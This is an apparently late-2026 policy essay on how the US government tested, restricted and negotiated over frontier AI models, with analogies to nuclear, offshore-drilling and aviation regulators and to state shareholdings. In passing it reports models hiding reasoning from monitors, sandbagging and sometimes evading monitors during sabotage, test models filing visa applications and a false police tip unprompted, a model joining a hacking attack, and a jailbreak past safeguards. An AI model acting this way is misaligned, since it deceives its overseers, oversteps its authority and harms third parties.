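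In early May, the Commerce Department also expanded model testing by signing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change of approach. Companies cooperated partly to avoid "more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

By mid-May, officials had drafted an executive order that would let developers voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the plan. On 21 May, Trump called off the signing when executives were already travelling to Washington for it. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want to "get in the way of that".

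Kahn attributes the change to last-minute lobbying. David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, called the president, as did Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies were building their own models. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would become licensing in practice, and that a later administration could make it compulsory. That could happen, but the same objection applies to almost any safety measure, however mild. The episode is the clearest case in 2026 of a safety measure failing because of the race with China, even though compliance would have been voluntary.

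Twelve days after that defeat, on 2 June, Trump signed a version that cut the review to 30 days at most, reportedly after more lobbying. The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details and ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Representative Don Beyer, who co-chairs the AI caucus in Congress, complained that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful review, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the actions that preceded the order, including Trump's removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies".

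A month is probably enough time to find out whether a model can break into a test network, but it is a short time to determine whether a model hides what it has done, especially if two laboratories get different results.

### The ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners. Both run on the same model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block dangerous requests. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the British institute and several private groups worked with Anthropic for thousands of hours to try to defeat those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

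Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get US permission before letting any foreign national use either model, The Edge Singapore reported. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone that day. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive had not ordered a general shutdown. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

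The letter cited national security but gave no details. The cause turned out to be a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer. They had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic replied that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The company warned that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases by frontier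 developers. But it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a fair and open procedure.

Outside experts agreed with Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk beyond those other public models already posed. O'Brien reported that Stamos said "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the ban, and that if the administration wanted to beat China, the ban was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do". The government has not published evidence to the contrary. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the government's own testing body, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

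### Negotiating the models' return

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. Fable 5, the safer version, remained unavailable for several more days. This order makes more sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the underlying model than if they thought it was too dangerous to run, since a few vetted defenders would have Mythos 5 but anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

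On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers, each approved by the administration. Two White House offices had asked for the limit. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied, though it had assessed Sol as not crossing its threshold for serious risk. It said this kind of government approval should not become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that appointees were deciding "company by company" who got the newest models, without any law or process.

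Trump's allies in the technology industry were angrier. Sacks wrote that the president had been right to call for a pro-innovation strategy and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish" for AI companies. Axios also reported that two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems matched the best American ones at cybersecurity, and Chinese developers faced no such limits. If those evaluations were right, hackers could switch to a Chinese model, so the ban did little to keep dangerous tools from them. But the United States would also have had little lead over China in hacking for the ban to put at risk.

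The Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). For models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised officials earlier access, staff to help with their tests, and computing power for government research. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time.

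The new classifier made Fable 5 worse for ordinary users. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints that the model now refused basic biology questions and handed routine coding tasks to an older model. Under the settlement, the government would see Anthropic's next models earlier and have more help testing them. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 and to strengthen American leadership in AI. The administration was approving models one at a time, four weeks after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing scheme.

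### The unpublished framework

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the general public on 9 July. On 4 August, the administration showed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies the rules for voluntary review that the June order required. It planned to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this baffling and wrote that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate the most important technology in the world.

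Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026) reports that the framework tests whether a model can find software vulnerabilities or support sophisticated cyberattacks. Those are good tests for a government worried about misuse, but they measure what a model can do when asked and don't show whether it will obey its operators. Companies also left the August briefings unsure how long a review would take, who would carry it out and what the government hoped to learn.

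Some secrecy is sensible, since a published list of hacking tests would help developers train their models to pass and might give attackers ideas. But secrecy also makes the government's conduct hard to judge. If a model deceived its testers, the public might never find out whether officials had asked the company to delay its release or had ignored the result. CAISI might once have published some of this, but after the June order Gizmodo reported doubts about whether CAISI could still share its findings with the public.

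### Who reviewed GPT-6 Astra?

GPT-6 Astra was the first major test of the new arrangements. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the model, which was still in development. Its own safety rules required it to slow the work down until it had suitable safeguards. The delay was therefore the company's decision, and a White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

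By 1 September, OpenAI had confirmed the Critical rating, the first it had given to any model. The rating means Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. During testing, Astra found two such flaws and combined them in one attack. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to keep the strongest hacking features for a small group of testers. OpenAI released the rest of the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first public warning.

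Officials probably tested Astra during those 27 days, before its release. OpenAI had said in August that it would work with "relevant government agencies" to test the model, and later in September a senior official told Politico that the policy for every new frontier model had been to review American models before foreign partners saw them. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, mentions no government approval, and neither OpenAI nor the administration has announced that officials asked for a delay or a change.

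The overview's evidence about misalignment is also mixed, as the fourth premise predicts. OpenAI found that Astra respected limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for seriously misaligned behaviour. But it was also better at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage.

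A cautious official could argue that a model that is better at hiding should not be sold until someone can explain why. An official who favored release could answer that the model hid mostly when testers asked it to, and that in ordinary work it behaved better than the model already on sale. Both arguments are reasonable, and the evidence was disputed. Astra went on sale without any known government action.

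OpenAI followed it with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, launching it in its workplace product, its coding tool and its interface for developers simultaneously, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Two weeks later, the British institute published results from its hardest simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in 12 times out of 12, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed before a technical fault ended the last one, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports. GPT-5.6 Sol, which officials had limited to about 20 customers in June, failed every time. (The institute had switched off the Astra models' safeguards, so the results measure their ability and not what an ordinary customer could make them do.)

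The government's public restrictions did not become stricter as models became more dangerous. Officials allowed the public release of Astra, which was far more capable at hacking than the model they had restricted that summer. No competitor's pause or treaty explains the difference. Officials may have had good reasons, since OpenAI had withheld Astra's strongest features without being ordered to, its safeguards had improved, and a review process now existed. They may also have remembered the criticism they received in June.

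### Keeping models from British testers

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. An official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and gave the further reason that "they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

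The security argument has some merit, because each additional organisation with early access is another place a model could leak from. But the institute is one of the world's most experienced testers of frontier models, and excluding it makes it less likely that anyone will notice misalignment before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had dropped the request by 11 October. British evaluators could again see American models early if the companies agreed.

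### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI in general, which he told federal agencies to adopt the same day.) The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have both an internal team and an outside auditor check the monitoring, and have a board committee oversee everyone involved. The monitoring must cover alignment, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical threats (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

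The accord is a better response to misalignment than the June ban because it applies while a company is still training a model. Its weakness is that it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Under the accord, a company that found a problem would have to report it to its own board but would not have to stop.

Within two weeks, on 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. An Anthropic model had also sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder. Nobody outside Anthropic had tricked the models into doing this, so the incidents are closer to misalignment than to misuse. They did little harm, since the department processed none of the applications.

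The response came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump had announced on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its leaders told Anthropic to inform the public and compensate for any damage, and told all AI companies to report such incidents immediately. They said in a statement to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*) that reporting was "not optional", but they named no penalty for failing to report and did not say which law imposed the duty.

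Officials also did not order Anthropic to stop using or training the model. The company had told them that the activity was over, so a halt might have achieved nothing. But they had just learned that a leading developer had taken until late September to discover what its model did in May and August. An aviation regulator that received similar news about an aircraft would at least have asked whether it should keep flying during the investigation.

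The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", and discussed no new laws or rules. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may allow the industry to set up its own body for safety and security standards. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the Force who led the Pentagon's attempt to obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions, will build the system for reporting incidents.

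Trump's remarks about AI varied over time and by audience. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he told Reuters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had bad elements that needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Concern about falling behind China had also been his reason for postponing the order in May. He is evidently willing to support safety measures that he thinks will not endanger the country's lead, but it is unclear what he would do about a measure that would.

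### Why did officials ban Fable 5?

The simplest explanation is that officials were worried about hackers, as they had been since Mythos appeared in April. The Amazon report seemed to show that the public version had a flaw, and restricting GPT-5.6 two weeks later fits the same concern. But the ban was poorly matched to the danger, because it left on sale several models that could do everything in the report. It also applied only to foreigners, so it locked out Anthropic's own foreign engineers but would not have hindered an American criminal. Officials may have chosen this approach because export-control law gave the Commerce Department a quick way to act against foreign users, while no statute allowed them to recall a model.

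Hostility to Anthropic probably played some part. The Pentagon had declared the company a risk to national security three months earlier, and officials had treated GPT-5.5 more gently than Mythos. Sacks complained that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington and "spiked the cortisol level" with talk of a cyber weapon. Anthropic also received an order, while OpenAI received only a request. But a government that just wanted to hurt Anthropic would not have restricted its main competitor as well, or allowed Mythos 5 to return after two weeks. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce". It left Anthropic working more closely with the government than before.

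The wish to control access explains more of the year's decisions than either of these. Officials limited who could join Glasswing, chose which organisations got Mythos 5 back, approved OpenAI's first customers and asked companies to keep models from British testers. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a shift of power from developers to the government. Officials can want control and also fear hackers, but an official who mainly wants control has no reason to stop a dangerous model once the people they approve of have it.

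Anthropic explained the ban as "a misunderstanding". The letter contained no specifics, the company had received only verbal evidence, and the finding looked trivial once specialists examined it. A mistake could well explain why officials acted that Friday, but not why they went on to restrict GPT-5.6, which had nothing to do with the Amazon report.

The most likely account combines these explanations. Officials reasonably feared misuse and wanted a say in who used the strongest models. They also misjudged a technical report and gave Anthropic less benefit of the doubt than they might have given another company. This account would need revising if the Commerce Department released evidence more serious than the Amazon report, or if officials learned of an equally minor jailbreak in an OpenAI model and left that model on sale.

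### What the ban cost the government

The ban counts against the view that the race with China settles every decision. The administration forced Anthropic, a leading American company, to withdraw its best public model three days after launch. Anthropic said the ban affected a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and allies of the administration said the ban was helping China. Officials acted on weak evidence and made Anthropic show that the model was safe before it could return. Doubt kept the model off the market for 18 days in June 2026, contrary to the fourth premise, which assumes that doubt favours release.

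However, the government gave up very little by acting. The directive did not apply to Anthropic's other models, including the original Mythos, which the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use in April. Anthropic could keep developing new models, and it had Mythos 5.1 ready by September. As Chatham House observed, restricting models just before release does not slow frontier development. No official had to accept that China might pull ahead, because halting public sales for less than three weeks could hardly have caused that.

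The order was also poorly suited to forcing a real halt. It stopped all public use only because Anthropic could not tell its American customers from its foreign ones. A company that had checked passports at sign-up could have obeyed the same letter and kept serving Americans. Greenberg Traurig advises companies that use frontier models to find out which of their staff are foreign nationals, so the next such order may shut down much less.

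The main weakness of the June ban as evidence is that officials were worried about misuse. The case of GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on the Hugging Face platform in July, better shows how they treat misalignment. No user had asked for the attack, and OpenAI learned of it only a week later. Fortune (2026) reported that the company paused new training for two weeks and deactivated a second, unreleased model that had played a key part. On 4 August, Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that federal agencies could now use the GPT-5.6 models for their work.

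Officials restricted GPT-5.6 in June because people might misuse it, but in August they became its customers, weeks after it had helped to hack a company on its own. There is a reasonable defence of this, because agencies were buying the version with OpenAI's usual safeguards. OpenAI had turned those off for the test that led to the attack, and believes they would have prevented it. But the Amazon researchers had found much less cause for concern in Fable 5, and that was enough for a ban. If officials had applied the June standard to the July incident, they would at least have suspended GPT-5.6 while they checked OpenAI's explanation.

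The only model known to have been permanently shut down over such behaviour in 2026 was the unnamed one that OpenAI itself deactivated. The modest claim that governments mostly promote frontier AI therefore still holds, although officials interfered with releases far more than their 2025 plan had suggested. The bolder prediction that no government will halt a model alone while its rival continues also holds, because the June order restricted access but did not stop development. But its defenders can no longer argue that fear of China will keep officials from interfering with a leading model at all. The events of 2026 don't support the strongest version, that governments will never halt frontier AI whatever the evidence, because there was no case in which the administration saw overwhelming evidence of misalignment and refused to act.

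## When the state promotes or owns what it regulates

In 2026 the US government promoted and restricted the same AI companies, but it owned no shares in them. That may change, because OpenAI has discussed giving the government a stake and President Trump is interested. Governments have long promoted or owned other industries while regulating their safety. Nuclear power, offshore oil, aviation and water supply provide evidence of how this affects regulation.

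### The commission that promoted reactors and licensed them

An agency has a dual mandate when it must both promote an industry and regulate its safety. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had one from 1954, when Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. The AEC paid for reactor research, encouraged utilities to build plants, and decided whether each plant was safe enough to license.

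The conflict affected what the AEC told the public. In the mid-1960s its scientists estimated that the worst possible reactor accident could kill 45,000 people. The AEC withheld the estimate until 1973.

Promoting nuclear power also affected which designs the AEC would reject. In 1972 Stephen Hanauer, a senior safety adviser, proposed that the agency stop approving a type of containment, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. This type used water to condense escaping steam, so it could be smaller and cheaper than others. Joseph Hendrie, a senior licensing official, found the idea attractive but replied that such a reversal "could well be the end of nuclear power". It would have cast doubt on plants already running and blocked others under review. The AEC kept approving the design.

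Hendrie, a regulator, stated the third premise in his reply. The more plants the AEC had approved, the more it stood to lose by admitting a flaw the plants shared.

In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, giving research and promotion to one new agency and safety to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In March 1979 the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down because of an error in calculating whether their pipes would survive an earthquake.

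The split may not explain the shutdown of the five reactors, because five reactors are much easier to give up than a design used across the country. The AEC itself had ordered 21 reactors to shut for pipe inspections a few months before it was abolished, so a dual mandate evidently did not prevent temporary halts at particular plants. The mandate seems to have mattered most when the fault lay in something the whole industry relied on, which in AI could be a shared training method.

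### Offshore drilling and Fukushima

The Minerals Management Service leased the American seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them, and regulated the safety of their rigs. In 1991 it proposed requiring companies to adopt formal systems for managing safety. The industry objected, and the systems were still voluntary on 20 April 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting a leak that lasted 87 days. The presidential commission that investigated the spill concluded that the agency had put revenue ahead of safety. It also blamed small budgets and a lack of expertise, which separating leasing from safety regulation would not have fixed.

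After the explosion, the government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf for more than four months, even though this meant giving up revenue and nobody had shown that the other rigs were unsafe. It then split the service's work among separate bodies for leasing, revenue and safety.

In Japan, the nuclear safety agency belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary inquiry found in 2012 that the agency and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the Fukushima Daiichi site could cut off all its electricity. The agency never made TEPCO fix the problem. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the plant's electricity, and three reactors melted down. All three had the kind of containment Hanauer had wanted to ban.

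Germany responded to the Fukushima accident by speeding up its exit from nuclear power. Japan kept the industry but set up a new regulator outside the economy ministry and made every reactor pass stricter tests before restarting. In 2024 the regulator refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault beneath it, the first refusal under the new rules. The evidence about the fault was disputed, and the regulator treated that doubt as a reason to refuse.

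These histories have a selection problem, because people study regulators whose industries had disasters. Some agencies with dual mandates probably did their jobs well enough that nobody investigated them. The documents still show how the conflict worked. Officials in all three agencies had a warning or a proposed remedy years before the reform and put off acting on it.

### Who grounded the 737 MAX

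The Boeing 737 MAX is a test case of a home regulator with no formal duty to promote the industry it oversees. Congress had removed the promotion of aviation from the duties of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1996, but Boeing was still one of the country's largest exporters and a clear national champion.

A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the suspected fault but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fault could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

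1. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March. The FAA told airlines the same day that it was still airworthy.
2. Britain and then the EU grounded it on 12 March. Boeing's chief executive phoned President Trump to vouch for it, and the FAA said that it had found "no basis to order grounding".
3. Canada grounded it on 13 March, and the United States followed a few hours later. The FAA cited new satellite data and evidence from the crash site that linked the two accidents.

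China had reasons besides safety to ground the aircraft first. It was in a trade war with the United States and was developing a competitor to the 737, while Europe was home to Boeing's rival Airbus. But Chinese airlines flew nearly a hundred of the aircraft, more than those of any other country, so the decision was costly for them.

The order fits the idea that governments act sooner when the main cost falls on a foreign company. But the difference was only two days, and the larger failure was that no major regulator grounded the MAX in the five months between the crashes. The FAA bears most of the blame for that, since it had certified the aircraft and had the alarming estimate. Foreign regulators had relied on its judgment, much as governments without their own testers would have to rely on American officials to assess an American model.

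Once the FAA acted, it kept the MAX on the ground for 20 months. The grounding cost Boeing around $20 billion and helped Airbus overtake it as the world's largest aircraft maker. This is good evidence that a government can halt its champion's most important product even while a foreign rival gains. It is weaker evidence that a government would do so when the risk is disputed, because 346 people had died and most of the world had already banned the aircraft. American airlines flew only about a fifth of the fleet, so the FAA's decision on 13 March added little to what Boeing had already lost.

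A dangerous AI model might never face that kind of foreign pressure because, while an airliner has to land in other countries, a developer or a defence ministry can run a model entirely within its own country.

Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of Boeing in 2020. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded 171 MAX 9s the next day. It had apparently learned from two earlier crashes to act on less evidence.

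### When a government owns the plant

Ownership could affect regulation differently from promotion, since an owner loses money when a regulator is strict. *When Governments Regulate Governments*, by David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro (2016), compared publicly and privately owned facilities subject to the same American laws, using regression models to account for other differences between them. The study covered more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and more than 4,200 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013.

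| | Publicly owned facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking the Clean Air Act | 9% more likely |
| Serious ("high priority") clean air violations | 20% more likely |
| Health violations of drinking water law | 14% more |
| Failures to monitor drinking water properly | 29% more likely |
| Fines after a clean air violation | 20% less likely |
| Formal enforcement after a drinking water violation | 3% less likely |

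These are relative differences. If 100 plants in a larger group of private plants broke the Clean Air Act, about 109 plants in that group would have broken it under public ownership.

Konisky and Teodoro attribute the pattern to politics. A city that wants to clean up its power plant has to raise taxes or bills, which voters resent. A regulator's threats also work less well against the city, because a fine falls on taxpayers and nobody can put the city out of business. A mayor who dislikes an order can complain to other politicians, often more effectively than a company can.

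The study is unusually relevant because it covers thousands of ordinary facilities instead of a few disasters. But ownership was not randomly assigned, so some unmeasured difference between public and private facilities could explain part of the gap. Most of the public facilities also belonged to local governments, while state or federal officials enforced the law. If the federal government owned an AI company, it would be regulating itself, and the conflict could be worse. However, the study is about whole ownership and routine violations, so its findings may not apply to a government that holds 5% of a company and does not run it, or to a decision as unusual as halting a frontier model.

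### From Intel to OpenAI

By December 2026 the Trump administration had acquired shares in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The best known is the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government took a 9.9% stake in Intel by converting federal grants into shares at $20.47 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The government still holds the shares, which cost $8.9 billion, and Trump claimed in autumn 2026 that they had made it about $60 billion.

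Intel did not feel free to refuse. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) reports that board papers unsealed in a shareholder lawsuit record a Commerce Department lawyer warning Intel not to mistake the talks for a negotiation. The papers also record advice that "rejection will have consequences" and that the board should consider the benefits of having a friend in the administration. A company that gives up shares to gain such a friend may expect gentler treatment from its regulators, whatever the shares are worth.

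NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested a government shareholding to Trump in early 2025. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported a proposed stake of 5%, which Tom's Hardware calculates was worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation of $852 billion. Altman wanted every leading American developer to give the same stake to a public fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not agreed to take part.

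News of OpenAI's offer came six days after the company delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An investor told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). Altman had been suggesting it for over a year, so the delay cannot have prompted it, though the delay may have made the idea more attractive.

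Trump has since ruled out nationalising the leading developers but said he "might" take shares in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration both denied having discussed a stake, and no deal with OpenAI had been announced by early December. Congress would have to create a fund, choose an agency to hold the shares and decide how to use the proceeds, according to *AI*, an analysis by the free-market think tank American Action Forum.

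In late November, Trump said it was "probably not too late" for the government to take a stake in Nvidia, but that he had made no proposal to the company (EconoTimes' *Trump Raises Prospect of U.S. Government Ownership in Nvidia* (2026)). Shares in Nvidia would give the government a different interest from shares in OpenAI. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer, so halting one model would barely affect it, but a worldwide limit on training could ruin it.

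Senator Bernie Sanders wants a far larger holding. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, and put the shares in a fund he expects to be worth $7 trillion. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares, and a 5% annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000, Newsday reported. Neither chamber has passed the bill, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

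### What a halt would cost a shareholder

Suppose the government holds 5% of OpenAI, and halting the company's best model for six months cuts its market value by 30%. The government's stake would lose $12.8 billion in value, about what the federal government spends in 16 hours. Even if OpenAI became worthless, the government would lose only $42.6 billion, on shares it had received for free.

| Fall in OpenAI's value | Loss on a 5% holding | Loss on a 50% holding |
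|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4.3 billion | $42.6 billion |
| 30% | $12.8 billion | $128 billion |
| 100% | $42.6 billion | $426 billion |

These sums are small compared with what a halt might prevent. If a catastrophe would cost the United States $30 trillion, roughly a year's output, a halt that lowered its chance by 0.04 percentage points would be worth the $12.8 billion. For the 50% holding, the halt would need to lower the chance by about 0.4 points.

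A government that weighed the whole country's interests would not count the loss on its own OpenAI shares as an extra cost. If OpenAI's value falls by $256 billion, its owners lose $256 billion whether they are pension funds or the Treasury. Giving the government 5% only moves part of that loss onto its own books. Shares therefore make officials more reluctant to regulate only if they care more about public losses than private ones. They probably do, because voters blame them for public losses.

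Trump pays attention to how the government's investments perform. He joked that he "should be a stockbroker" while praising the Intel deal, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*. A president who boasts about a $60 billion gain would find it awkward to order something that wiped out a visible part of it. But government shares might add little to the interest he already has in the industry's success, since he has staked his legacy on winning the AI race, as Basu (2026) argues in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together*.

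A dividend would be a stronger obstacle to a halt. On Sanders's figures, the fund would pay out $350 billion a year, or about $1,030 a person. If a halt to all frontier training cut the fund's value by 30%, each payment would fall by about $310, and a family of four would lose more than $1,200 a year. Voters would complain to politicians immediately about the loss, but would never see the disaster that the halt had prevented. Halting OpenAI's model alone would cut each payment by only about $19, assuming the other companies kept their value.

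OpenAI's competitors might well gain if a government stopped an OpenAI model. If they picked up half of what OpenAI lost, a government with 5% of every developer would lose $6.4 billion instead of $12.8 billion. Holding shares in the whole industry therefore makes it cheaper to stop one company's model, but not to stop all of them. Holding shares in only one developer could be the worst arrangement for fair enforcement, because the government would profit from restricting that developer's competitors.

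### Could voting shares make restraint easier?

Nat Purser, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told NOTUS that the government "would be a shareholder and a regulator at the same time", and might enforce safety rules less strictly to protect its investment. Sanders, by contrast, sees public ownership as a way to restrain AI. He said in his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the American people "must have the ability to slow it down", and his bill is meant to give them that ability through votes.

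Sanders's case for government ownership is stronger than the usual objection allows, because an owner with enough votes could stop a training run before there was a model to restrict. The US order of June 2026, by contrast, applied to models that Anthropic had already released. Government directors would also see internal test results and could act on them without waiting for Congress to pass a safety law. The American Action Forum mainly objects that government directors would slow innovation and coordinate the whole industry, which supporters of a halt would welcome.

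Whether the votes would outweigh the conflict of interest depends on how the holding is designed.

- **Shares without real votes.** The government agreed to vote its Intel shares with the company's board on most matters. A similar deal with OpenAI would give it money to lose but no new power to stop anything, so it would be worse for restraint than owning nothing.
- **A small holding with ordinary votes.** At 5% the government could ask awkward questions but not outvote anyone. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, so even a much larger shareholder might be unable to replace its directors.
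- **Half the votes.** Sanders's commission could block major decisions, but it would also manage a fund whose payments depended on AI companies' profits. It would have both the power to order a halt and the strongest financial reason not to.
- **A veto without the money.** A "golden share" gives its holder a veto over certain decisions and need not pay any dividend. If a safety agency held one that covered dangerous training runs and releases, it could stop a model without losing anything on its shares.

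The golden share is the most promising of these, but so far the government has used one to protect jobs and production. It obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel in 2025, and when the company planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois that September, officials made it continue by threatening a veto. For AI, the law would have to provide a veto over starting or continuing an activity, rather than over ending one, and specify which test results should trigger it.

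Congress could also change the bill to reduce the conflict. It could give the votes to a safety commission and leave the dividends to a separate fund, so that the people deciding on a halt would not be responsible for the payments. Basing each dividend on the fund's average value over five years would soften the effect of a halt on voters. In the earlier example, a 30% fall would cut the first payment by about $60 instead of $310.

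None of this would help much if the president could replace commissioners who voted for a halt. The NRC has had no duty to promote nuclear power since Congress created it, but in 2025 Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months and dismissed one of its commissioners. A president would be far more tempted to control a commission with votes in every leading AI company, and one who wanted to win the race with China could use those votes to make a cautious company go faster.

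## Weapons programmes ended by the states that ran them

Several states have ended weapons programmes after years of work, some of them while a rival continued its own. These cases are closer than the grounding of an airliner to the decision whether to restrain an AI model that could put a country ahead of its rivals, because a government that gives up a weapon has to fear that an enemy will use the same kind of weapon against it.

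### Nixon gives up biological weapons

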